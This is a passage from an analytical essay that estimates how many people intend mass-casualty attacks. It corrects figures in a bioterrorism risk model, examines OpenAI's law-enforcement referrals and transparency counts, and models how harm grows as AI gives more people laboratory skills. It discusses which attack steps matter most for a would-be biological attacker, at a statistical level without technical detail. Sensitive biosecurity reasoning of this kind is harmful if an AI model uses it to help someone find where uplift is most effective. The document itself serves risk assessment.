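Two errors in the main text explain most of the disagreement. The adult population of the United States has averaged about 175 million since the war, so 32 presidential plots in 78 years is 32 in 13.7 billion person-years, or one in about 430 million. The appendix correctly gives roughly one in 400 million, but the main text gives 32 in 400 million, which makes the rate about forty times too high. The main text also assumes two biological cases in thirty years and divides them by 200 million person-years, but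 20 million graduates over thirty years is 600 million person-years. This lowers the rate from 0.01 to 0.003 per million person-years.

The main model's figure of 0.03 per million for science graduates seems to depend on these two numbers, since 0.03 is the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. Righetti explains only that he gave more weight to past events than to the survey. The geometric mean of the corrected values, 0.003 and 0.002, is a little under 0.003.

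The appendix also has two smaller errors. An annual rate of one in a billion among 20 million people is one attempt in 50 years, not 25, and a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion covers two orders of magnitude, not three. Neither error changes its conclusion of 0.001.

After correction, most of the estimates that do not depend on the survey lie between 0.0005 and 0.01, and 0.002 to 0.003 is a sensible central value. That would mean two or three people a year in a population of a billion, compared with one in the appendix and thirty in the main model. How much the correction lowers the model's central estimate of a 1% yearly chance of a lone-actor attack depends on which groups' rates are too high. If only the rate for science graduates is, the estimate falls to about 0.7%, because laboratory biologists account for most of the risk. If the rates for biologists and for the less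 trained are also ten times too high, it falls to 0.1%.

Even the corrected rates may be too high, because Hadshar's cases come from several countries, while the belief-based calculation treats the 20 million graduates as part of the American population. There are several times as many science graduates worldwide. Dividing her seven groups by all the world's adults gives only 0.00003 per million person-years, but most of those adults could never have attempted anything of the kind.

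### Few known cases and an unknown number of hidden ones

Allowing only for chance, two cases in 600 million person-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.012 per million person-years. The main model's rate of 0.03 is above this range. At that rate, we would expect 18 cases in thirty years, so about 16 would have to be missing from the record.

That is possible. American police forces have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they deal with locally, and they sometimes keep cases quiet. Righetti thinks the CBRN database lists too few "proto-plots", or plots at an early stage, with only three. Specialists told him that more than thirty times as many people want to use ricin as public records show. If the same were true of epidemics, a recorded rate of 0.003 would mean a real rate of about 0.09.

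But ricin is a doubtful guide. Because people can use it against a particular enemy, it attracts those with ordinary motives for murder, so an unreported ricin case is little evidence of a wish to kill thousands of strangers. Anyone who prefers 0.03 can still defend it, but only by appealing to a belief about hidden plots, because the known cases do not support it.

### The case that almost nobody wants this

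Sceptics of mass-casualty terrorism can accept all these figures and still think they exaggerate the danger. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, or sometimes just the company of other militants, and bombs and assassinations serve those purposes with much less work. An epidemic would also kill the attacker's own side. When al-Qaeda and the Islamic State explored unconventional weapons, they directed their scientists towards ones that do not spread from person to person.

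Terrorists are also conservative about methods. No terrorist attack has started an epidemic that spread from person to person, and many people attribute this to the difficulty of starting one. Even al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity. Lone actors usually choose simpler plots than groups do. The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much harm a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have increased al-Qaeda's or the Islamic State's interest in biological weapons.

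The record also supports the sceptics. One history of the subject found only 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons. The evidence for a large hidden population of would-be mass killers comes mostly from surveys, which are weakest at measuring very rare traits. Correcting the arithmetic has also lowered the estimates.

This argument is strong for terrorists in general but weaker for the one person in several hundred million at issue here. A lone actor has few allies to protect, and somebody who hates all of humanity has none. Torres found members of online communities who openly welcomed the idea of a new disease and accepted that it would kill indiscriminately. Nearly all of them were presumably just talking, but a rate of 0.003 per million means only one serious person in more than 300 million. Novelty can also attract attackers, because an unprecedented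 attack is certain to get attention. Al-Qaeda's leaders did eventually approve the plan for 11 September.

### Would more people try if they could succeed?

All these rates come from conditions in which an attempt would almost certainly fail, so the incident counts all leave out people who held back for that reason. Righetti doubles the rate for non-specialists with strong help from AI to account for these people, but the factor of two is a judgment.

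The true factor could be much larger, judging by the expert survey. Its respondents thought laboratory biologists were about a hundred times as likely to make an attempt as people with less expertise, and Righetti's own rate is ten times as high for biologists as for other science graduates. Biologists may try more often because they know that they could succeed, or because their work keeps the idea in their minds. If the first explanation is right, a tool that gave other graduates the same ability would also raise their rate of attempts towards that of biologists. By Righetti's figures, that would be a tenfold increase, not a twofold one. If the second is right, the tool would change c but have little effect on r. The gap is only a forecast, because biologists and others have made too few attempts for anyone to measure it.

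## What do AI companies see among their own users?

AI companies can see what people write while they are still planning, which databases of attacks and attempts miss. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in the post *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the referrals concerned possible violence that the company had spotted on ChatGPT.

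### From referrals to a rate

At the end of July, ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026). By 30 September it had more than 1.2 billion, according to the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), so the average for the quarter was roughly 1.1 billion. Two hundred referrals a quarter is 800 a year, or about 0.7 per million users a year (0.8 assuming one billion users). That is at least 15 times the rate of lone-actor terrorism in rich countries.

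Most of these referrals probably concern threats to particular people rather than mass harm, judging by the two cases for which OpenAI linked to news reports. Rijo describes both. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that investigators received the man's queries but not ChatGPT's replies. The other was a cyberstalking case in Florida.

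But OpenAI's 800 referrals a year are far too few to be a count of all dangerous users. At the American annual homicide rate of 50 to 80 per million people, a billion people would commit 50,000 to 80,000 homicides a year. Even if every referral concerned a real plan to kill, the referrals would equal only between 1% and 2% of that number.

The number of referrals depends on at least three things besides the size of the user base: how many users have a violent plan, how many of those reveal it in a chat, and how many of the revealing chats the company detects and considers serious enough to report. If ten users per million have a plan each year, 20% of them reveal it, and OpenAI reports 40% of those, there would be 0.8 referrals per million. Two planners per million would produce the same number if 80% revealed the plan and OpenAI reported half of those. The published total is consistent with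 both cases, and it also includes an unknown number of harmless people.

The company can change the last factor whenever it likes. In the process Gizmodo described in 2025, software flags a conversation, a person reviews it, and the reviewer may report an imminent threat to the police. If OpenAI told its reviewers to report less certain cases, referrals could suddenly double without any change in its users. A stricter rule would reduce them. Under an earlier rule, OpenAI banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker without telling the police. Detection can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes such a failure in a related system.

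### Users at risk of suicide or psychosis

OpenAI has published much more about users who may harm themselves than about those who may harm others. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so these shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI gave no such estimate for plans to hurt somebody else in that release.

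OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the signs and then estimated how often they appear in conversations. The results are not diagnoses, and the company warned that small differences in method can change them greatly. For example, if 0.05% of users truly showed the signs, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would report 0.15%, three times the true share.

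A weekly share also can't be turned into a yearly one without knowing how long people stay at risk. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed the signs every week, and nearly 8% if they were different people each week. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, 1.4% of adults reported making a suicide plan in the past year. That would match OpenAI's figure if each of those people showed signs in about five or six weeks of the year, which is believable. ChatGPT's users are not all American adults, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

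No similar check is possible for intent to cause mass harm. That intent is thousands of times rarer, so false alarms would far outnumber the real cases, as careless answers do in surveys.

### What other published counts leave out

Companies publish several other figures that look like measures of dangerous use, but each was designed for another purpose.

| Count | Period | Number | Main omission |
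|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's referrals over possible violence | July–September 2026 | over 200 | Dangerous users whom OpenAI missed, or banned without a referral |
| Emergency requests from governments to OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 28 | Anyone the authorities did not already suspect |
| Other government requests to OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 766 | The suspected crime |
| OpenAI's child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | The number of people behind the reports |
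| Accounts banned by Anthropic | July–December 2025 | well over a million | The reasons for the bans and the number of people |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the government requests and child-safety reports. Police make the government requests, whereas the company makes referrals on its own initiative, so the two can't be added together. Most requests are for data such as account details, not the content of chats. Emergency requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the first 10. The number may have risen only because more police forces have learned that they can ask.

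In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made roughly 270 child-safety reports per million user-years, more than 300 times its rate of violence referrals, based on an average of around 950 million weekly users. Part of the difference arises because American companies must report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise known images automatically, while deciding whether a violent message is a real plan takes judgment. OpenAI also notes that it may submit several reports about one user.

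Counts of these reports may reflect little about how users behave. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's child-safety reports had risen from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Weekly users roughly quadrupled in about the same time, so reports per user rose about twentyfold. New features such as image uploads and better detection are much more likely explanations than a change of that size in users' behaviour within a year.

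Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how many accounts it bans but not how many of those bans were over violence. Many bans at any large online service are for fraud or spam, and a single spammer can run thousands of accounts. Google's reports on the misuse of its Gemini models are mainly case studies of state-backed hackers and propagandists. OpenAI publishes similar case studies, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. These are organised groups seeking money or influence, so the case studies are almost no help in estimating how many individuals want to kill.

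### Attackers who used chatbots

Police have found chatbot conversations on the devices or accounts of several attackers. The table lists four of the better-documented cases from 2025.

| Attack | Known use of a chatbot | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January: a soldier blew up a truck outside a hotel and shot himself; seven people had minor injuries | He asked ChatGPT about explosives | Not established. OpenAI said that the answers contained public information and warnings |
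| Florida State University, April: a student shot two people dead | He discussed shootings with ChatGPT | Disputed. The gun belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy |
| Palm Springs, California, May: a man bombed a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four others | He used an AI chat program for research on explosives | Not established. Prosecutors said that another man supplied material for the bomb |
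| Pirkkala, Finland, May: a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school | He reportedly used ChatGPT while writing a manifesto | No sign that it did. A stabbing requires no technical help |

Nobody has shown that any of these attacks would have failed, or killed fewer people, without the chatbot, but that doesn't mean the chatbot made no difference. The Las Vegas attacker was an experienced special forces soldier who could have found the same information with a search engine, but a chatbot may have saved him time. To measure uplift, investigators would need to know what the attacker could already do, what the tool added and whether the addition mattered. Public accounts seldom cover the attacker's prior abilities. The Florida case also involves a dispute over encouragement, which is even harder to measure than technical help. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI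 in April 2026. The company says ChatGPT gave factual answers and did not promote violence.

The Palm Springs bomber thought it was wrong to bring people into existence, a view close to that of Torres's negative utilitarians, yet he bombed a single clinic. This is only one case, but it adds to the doubt about Righetti's guess at how often violent people with such beliefs would try to cause a pandemic.

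We should expect some attackers to use chatbots because so many people do. If 40% of American adults used one regularly and chatbots had no influence on violence, about 14 of the FBI's 34 active shooters in 2025 would still be expected to be users. A list of attackers with ChatGPT accounts is therefore not evidence by itself that chatbots cause attacks. It would be a sign of influence if attackers were much more likely to use chatbots than other people of the same age and sex, or if their attacks were more complex than their skills would suggest.

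Press coverage also mixes these attacks with killings within families. Gizmodo mentions a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) mentions fantasies about killing relatives in a case where the user's mother and brother later died. Such cases raise serious questions about chatbots, but they aren't evidence about the wish to kill strangers.

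### What the earlier rates predict

The table applies the rates from terrorism and mass shootings to ChatGPT's users to estimate how many attackers to expect among them. It assumes a billion users, of whom 150 million live in the United States, though the American share is a guess. For other countries, it uses a seventh of the American rate of public attacks, in line with the international comparison of shootings.

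| Kind of event | Rate per million person-years | Expected among a billion users each year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at catastrophic harm | 0.002 to 0.003 | 2 to 3 |
| Lone-actor terrorist plots and attacks | 0.01 to 0.05 | 10 to 50 |
| Public attacks that harm three or more people | 0.14 in the US, 0.02 elsewhere | about 40 |
| Known plots for such attacks, including completed ones | two to six times as many | 75 to 230 |
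| OpenAI's referrals, for comparison | 0.8 | at least 800 |

Terrorist plots and plots for public attacks together total about 85 to 280 a year, with a little double counting because some public attackers are terrorists. OpenAI makes three to nine times as many referrals, so it could be reporting all of these plotters along with several hundred people who threaten a relative or a former partner. It could also be reporting hardly any of the plotters. The cases it has publicised fit the second possibility at least as well as the first, but they are weak evidence because there are only two and the company chose them.

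The predictions of around 40 completed public attacks a year among users, plus some terrorist attacks, are far higher than the handful of attackers the press has reported using chatbots. This gap does not mean that ChatGPT's users are unusually peaceful, because many attackers will have used the chatbot only for things like homework or recipes, and police often publish nothing about an attacker's chats, particularly when the attacker is dead and there will be no trial. Half of the school attackers in the Secret Service's study did nothing observable to prepare beyond talking about the attack, so some may have had nothing to ask a chatbot.

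The comparison is impossible for catastrophic intent. Two or three people a year would not be noticeable among 800 referrals, and no company publishes how many users it has banned or reported over serious attempts to cause an epidemic. A count of zero would not be very informative either. If an average of three such people used ChatGPT each year and half of them revealed their plans to it, there would still be a 22% chance that nobody revealed such a plan in a given year.

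### Users are not a random sample

The predictions assume that users resemble the general public, but users are younger. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that nearly half of all messages from adults came from users under 26. Violent crime is most common among young men, so the number of would-be attackers among users may be higher than the table suggests. Minors, whom that figure excludes, also matter because many recent plots have involved them.

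ChatGPT's users also come from an unusual mix of countries. OpenAI does not offer it in China or Russia, and many users live in India, Brazil and other countries where rates from the United States and Europe are a poor guide. Terrorism is concentrated in war zones, where fewer people are likely to have access to ChatGPT. The rich-country rate is a reasonable starting point for users in London or Toronto, but nobody has calculated a rate for the whole user base.

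People's reasons for using a chatbot affect how much the company can see. Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Nearly nine in ten teenagers use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). Somebody who plans an attack will have these ordinary purposes too. A careful attacker may also avoid discussing the plan with a chatbot if the company that runs it is known to call the police. The people OpenAI reports to the police are therefore likely to be more impulsive or isolated than would-be attackers in general.

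The number of users is uncertain. An OpenAI study acknowledges that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to duplicate counts, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If the 1.2 billion weekly users were a billion people with 1.2 accounts each, every rate per person would be 20% higher. But a weekly count leaves out occasional users, whom OpenAI can also refer, and this makes the referral rate look higher than it is. Company totals also don't always cover the same products. The billion active users in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) include users of products other than ChatGPT, such as the programming tool Codex.

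These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about thresholds and detection. Duplicate accounts might shift a rate by a fifth or a half, while a new rule for reviewers could change it severalfold. Duplicates distort figures for banned accounts much more, because people who expect a ban have a reason to open several accounts and banned users can return under another name.

### What would make the Community Safety Report useful?

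OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it can decide which data are relevant. Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that it ends automatically.

The most useful addition would be separate totals for referrals involving threats to a particular person, plans to attack a crowd, and attempts to get a biological, chemical or similar weapon. Each total could then be compared with the rate of that kind of violence. The totals should count people, not accounts or messages, and come with the number of users in each country and age group. Very small numbers might have to be combined or rounded to protect the people concerned.

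OpenAI could also publish how many cases remain after each step, from automatic flags through human review and bans to referrals. If flags stayed level while referrals doubled, readers would know that the company had lowered its threshold. The report would need to date every rule change, even in its first edition, because new safeguards began to roll out during the period that edition covers. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a feature that ends a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and repeated cases can lead to a paused account. Users who learn about this feature may say less, which would lower the number of flags even if just as many of them wanted to kill.

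To show how many referrals concerned a real danger, the company could report how often the police took no action, made an arrest or found a weapon, although it will not always hear back. An arrest doesn't prove intent, as the Brazilian case shows, and a referral that leads to treatment instead of charges may have prevented an attack.

A count of the people OpenAI missed would be the most valuable figure and the hardest to obtain. The company could take an outside list, such as the FBI's list of active shooters for the year, and work with the police to find out which of them had accounts, what they wrote and whether the system flagged it. If 14 had accounts and OpenAI had flagged five of them before the attacks, the detection rate would be 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%. Combining several years of data would narrow this wide range, and other companies could use the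 same list.

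## How does expected harm grow as more people get access?

Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to more than 1.2 billion. If the new users are like the earlier ones, the expected number of attackers among all users has also grown by about half. But a product reaches different kinds of people at different times, and some tools change what people can do, so harm can grow much more slowly or much faster than the number of users.

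### More users of the same kind

Suppose everyone with access is equally likely to carry out an attack, at a rate of 0.01 attacks per million people a year, the bottom of the range for lone-actor terrorism in rich countries. Each additional million users then adds 0.01 expected attacks a year, whether it is the first million or the thousandth. The chance of at least one attack can't keep rising by a fixed amount, because it can't exceed 100%.

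| Users | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one | Percentage points added by the next million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.9 |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% | less than 0.0001 |

The thousandth group of a million users still adds to the expected harm, despite what the last column might suggest. The expected number of attacks keeps rising as more people get access, and each further bombing or shooting adds deaths. The chance of at least one attack is the better measure only if a single attack would do all the harm that could be done.

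### When groups differ

Real users differ, so the calculation has to treat each group separately and add up the results:

λ = N₁r₁c₁s₁ + N₂r₂c₂s₂ + …

As before, N is the number of people with access, r is their yearly rate of serious attempts, c is the chance that someone making an attempt is capable, and s is the chance that they aren't stopped. The next million users add more risk than the previous million if the product of r, c and s is higher among them. This would probably happen if a chatbot spread from peaceful countries into war zones, where armed organisations recruit.

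Each additional million users adds less expected harm than the first million if the most dangerous people tend to get access early. Suppose ten people in a billion want to use a tool to kill, and each of them is a hundred times as likely as anyone else to be among its first million users. The first million will then include about one of the ten. The remaining 999 million will include the other nine, or about 0.009 per million.

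Working with averages instead of groups can go badly wrong. If s is the same for everybody, the expected number of attacks per person is s times the average of r × c, and

average of r × c = average r × average c + covariance of r and c.

The covariance between skill and intent is negative if people who want to kill tend to lack the skill. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 100,000 have the skill to make some weapon and 100 want to use one. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If intent is ten times rarer among the skilled, it is 0.01. If a tool then gives the skill to a random half of the population, the expected number rises to 50, a 500-fold increase in the first case and a 5,000-fold increase in the second.

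In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the second case may be closer to the truth. Somebody able to release a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. Amodei worries that AI will break this link by giving a "disturbed loner" the ability of a virologist with a doctorate. If he is right about the correlation, the small number of past attacks is a poor guide to future risk, because much of the safety came from the people who wanted to kill lacking the ability that AI would give them.

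The evidence for a negative correlation between skill and intent is mixed. Lone-actor terrorists are more likely than the general population to be unemployed or have criminal convictions, which is consistent with it. But among people who tried to get biological agents and whose education is known, at least half had a university degree. Righetti assumes a positive correlation, with laboratory biologists ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an epidemic. The two views are compatible if biologists have less desire to kill but more often act on it because they could succeed.

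Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his argument, that a disturbed person may not want to use a disease as a weapon because it could infect the attacker, doesn't suit military-style fantasies, and takes months of patient work. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists can be patient, and that the motive only has to appear once. The last reply is true of any rate above zero, so it is equally consistent with an attack every ten years and one every ten thousand. Amodei suggests a scale of "millions of people and a few years of time", which we can combine with the corrected rate of 0.002 to 0.003 attempts per million person-years. Ten million people over five years would make at most 0.15 attempts, and three hundred million over the same period would make three to five. His conclusion therefore holds only if as many people have access as use the largest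 AI products, or if the rate of intent is higher than the record supports.

### Fewer steps, weaker attackers

A biological attack takes several steps, and a failure at any one of them ends it. Sandberg and Nelson modelled such a chain in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They assumed that actors' power follows a power law, so that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, and that the chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They found that if an attack happened, the likely culprit would be a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

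A made-up example shows why. One strong actor completes each step 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak actors each complete each step 30% of the time. Every actor tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes by the strong actor | Expected successes by the weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 24 |

Removing five steps helps the strong actor little, since they would probably have completed them anyway, but it multiplies the weak actors' successes by about 400. The number of people with access matters a great deal only when the chain is short.

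Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who fails. Someone with a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 1% chance at the fifth has a 0.66% chance of completing all five. Perfect help with the four easy steps raises that only to 1%, while help that lifts the hard step to 50% raises it to 33%. A tool can therefore score well on most parts of a task and still add little risk, and a small further improvement can then add a lot. The experts Righetti interviewed were less inclined to single out one step. Many compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops some attempts but not all.

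The chain model also implies that the sum should include organisations and states. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field concentrates on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* prioritises obstructing poorly resourced attackers. These priorities conflict less than they seem to, because organisations matter more for the risk today, while individuals matter more for how that risk changes as access widens.

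### Righetti's model, group by group

Righetti's calculation is the fullest published for individuals. It covers one person or a team of up to five who make a virus and start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He counts only people with enough money for the equipment and divides them into three groups by education.

Righetti estimates the group sizes by scaling American data up to the world. For biologists, he starts with the 2,600 new laboratory doctorates awarded each year in the United States, multiplies by 16 to include earlier years' graduates, keeps the 60% who could afford the project, and multiplies by about 3.5 to include other countries, which gives roughly 90,000. After checking this against private sources, he settles on 150,000, with a range from 40,000 to 400,000.

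He then compares the present with a future in which an AI system coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody has added further safeguards. The table lists his inputs, and the last row shows the expected number of releases calculated from them.

| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
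| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 in both cases | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.006, rising to 0.012 | 0.002, rising to 0.044 | 0.0007, rising to 0.013 |

The total rises from 0.0087 releases a year to 0.069. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from about 0.17% to 1.4%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, are medians from simulations that vary every input, and such medians can differ from the product of the central inputs.

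One row in Righetti's summary mislabels the 67% and 33% as the share of people "caught or stopped". His main text defines the same factor as a success rate, and only that reading comes near his published medians of 89,000 capable people before the AI system and 981,000 after. The central inputs give 152,000 and 1.4 million if the percentages are success rates, and 278,000 and 2.8 million if they are the share caught or stopped.

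| Published estimate, with 90% range | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it (Righetti) | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| The same (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
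| The same (reviewers) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers had Righetti's analysis in front of them, so their similar answers are weaker support than independent estimates would be.

The figure with the AI system is about seven times the figure without it in Righetti's estimate, and about six times in the reviewers'. These ratios are less uncertain than the figures themselves, because most of the uncertainty is about inputs common to both cases, such as how many people would try. If that number is higher than estimated, both figures rise together, so the overlap between their ranges doesn't make the increase doubtful.

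Most of the rise in risk comes from better laboratory skills. Using the central inputs, better skills alone would multiply the risk by 4.7, and doubled attempt rates alone would multiply it by 1.3. Together they would multiply it by 7.9, which is more than 4.7 × 1.3, because attempt rates double in the groups whose skills grow most. Science graduates account for about 70% of the added risk, assuming the share of them who can make a virus rises from 1% to 11%.

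In Righetti's median estimates, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are graduates and others, who attempt mass harm less often than biologists do. Applying the biologists' attempt rate to every newly capable person would considerably overstate the increase.

The same inputs show how much risk each million people add when they get the system.

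| Group that gets the system | Added releases a year per million people |
|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 0.04 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.002 |
| Others | 0.00006 |

A biologist adds about twenty times as much risk as another science graduate and over six hundred times as much as a member of the general public. But there are so many other science graduates that together they add seven times as much risk as the biologists. The risk added by each additional million users would fall if the system reached biologists first and the general public last, and rise if the order were reversed.

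Correcting the published attempt rates changes the increase in risk only if the error differs between groups. If only the graduates' rate is ten times too high, the AI system multiplies the risk by about four instead of eight. If all three rates are ten times too high, the risk is lower than estimated, but the AI system still multiplies it by eight.

The death figures, however, understate expected harm, because they are medians and expected harm is an average. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for a product of uncertain factors, the averages are about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the AI system and nearly 60,000 with it. Even using the medians, Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, which meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. If AI also helped people find more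 dangerous viruses, his median would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

### If one attack were enough

An epidemic that kills a million people is a catastrophe, but the world survives it and the calculation continues the next year. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considered attacks after which there is no next year. Sotos, a physician, wanted to know how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. If E people have the means and each has a yearly chance P of using them, the chance of surviving y years is

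C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of capable people and P is the chance that each causes destruction in a given year. With a million capable people and a P of one in a billion, the median is 700 years, and the chance of destruction in the first decade is 1%. If the number of capable people grows by 1% a year, a median that would otherwise be 600 years falls to about 190.

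To see how large E might become, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on at least five papers. The people able to destroy civilisation would come from this group if a suitable technique appeared, though nobody in it can do so now.

Sotos called a P of one in a billion optimistic, and the corrected rate of catastrophic attempts is higher, at two or three per billion person-years. With a million capable people, that rate gives civilisation a median survival of 230 to 350 years. P should be higher still, because it also covers accidents and incompetence. But the formula treats every use of the weapon as fatal to civilisation, which is much too strong an assumption for any known pathogen. Righetti estimates that a released virus has a one-in-five chance of spreading widely,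 and the top of his range for the death toll is 10 million, about 0.1% of humanity. Sotos's result is best read as a warning about a weapon nobody has, so expected deaths are a better guide to the risk from weapons people might soon make.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world where physics is different and anybody can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would then each destroy a city, though none of them could end civilisation alone. Bostrom calls people who would do such things even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will choose almost any action, however self-defeating, and that in a large enough population this fraction amounts to many people.

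The argument works only if the population multiplied by the rate is well above one, and Bostrom bases the rate on intuition. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. If each of them acted once in fifty adult years, there would be 0.02 attempts per million person-years, seven to ten times the corrected rate. The gap may be real, or it may reflect the difference between an easy weapon and one that takes at least a month of work. Bostrom's conclusion holds even at the corrected rate, because if that rate applied to all of the world's roughly 6 billion adults and they all had the means, there would still be 12 to 18 attempts a year.

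Bostrom also claims that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He assumes we don't know whether it would take one attacker, ten or thousands to devastate civilisation, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual then helps only if the number required lies between half the residual and all of it, a range of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the possibilities span three orders of magnitude, that range holds 10% of the probability. If they span six, it holds 5%. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access would help almost as little.

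In Righetti's model, by contrast, halving the attempt rate halves the risk, because the expected number of attacks is far below one. So Righetti and Bostrom disagree about which part of the curve the world is on. Nobody has yet caused a deliberate epidemic, which favours Righetti's view for now. If that view is correct, reducing the number of people who want to kill would reduce the risk in proportion. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes doing this through deradicalisation. Bostrom's pessimism would apply if attacks became so easy that many a year were likely even after such a reduction.

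### Attacks that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that people act independently. Imitation breaks that assumption by making attacks cluster, and AI adds another kind of dependence. If millions of people use the same system, a flaw in its safeguards affects all of them at once. If attacks average 0.1 a year and the risk is spread evenly, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one attack in any year and a 0.5% chance of two or more. If the same average risk all falls in the one year in ten when the safeguards fail, the chance of at least one drops to 6.3%, but the chance of two or more rises to 2.6%. Two epidemics at the same time could easily kill more than twice as many people as one, because the same hospitals and laboratories would have to handle both. Expected harm can therefore rise even if the expected number of attacks stays the same.

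Sotos notes that differences in P between people shorten a civilisation's life, since a single capable person who is certain to act is enough to end it. That is correct, although the effect is tiny when every P is small. Uncertainty about the base rate of intent, a P that everybody shares, has the opposite effect and makes survival more likely than the average P alone would suggest. With a million capable people and a P known to be one in a billion, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%. If P is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion, the average is unchanged but the chance of survival is 57%.

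A first successful attack would also change the risk of later ones. Bostrom expects it to draw attention to the method, leading more people to try it. It would presumably also lead to checks on materials and a search for other plotters. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and a formula with constant rates leaves out both.

### Cybercrime

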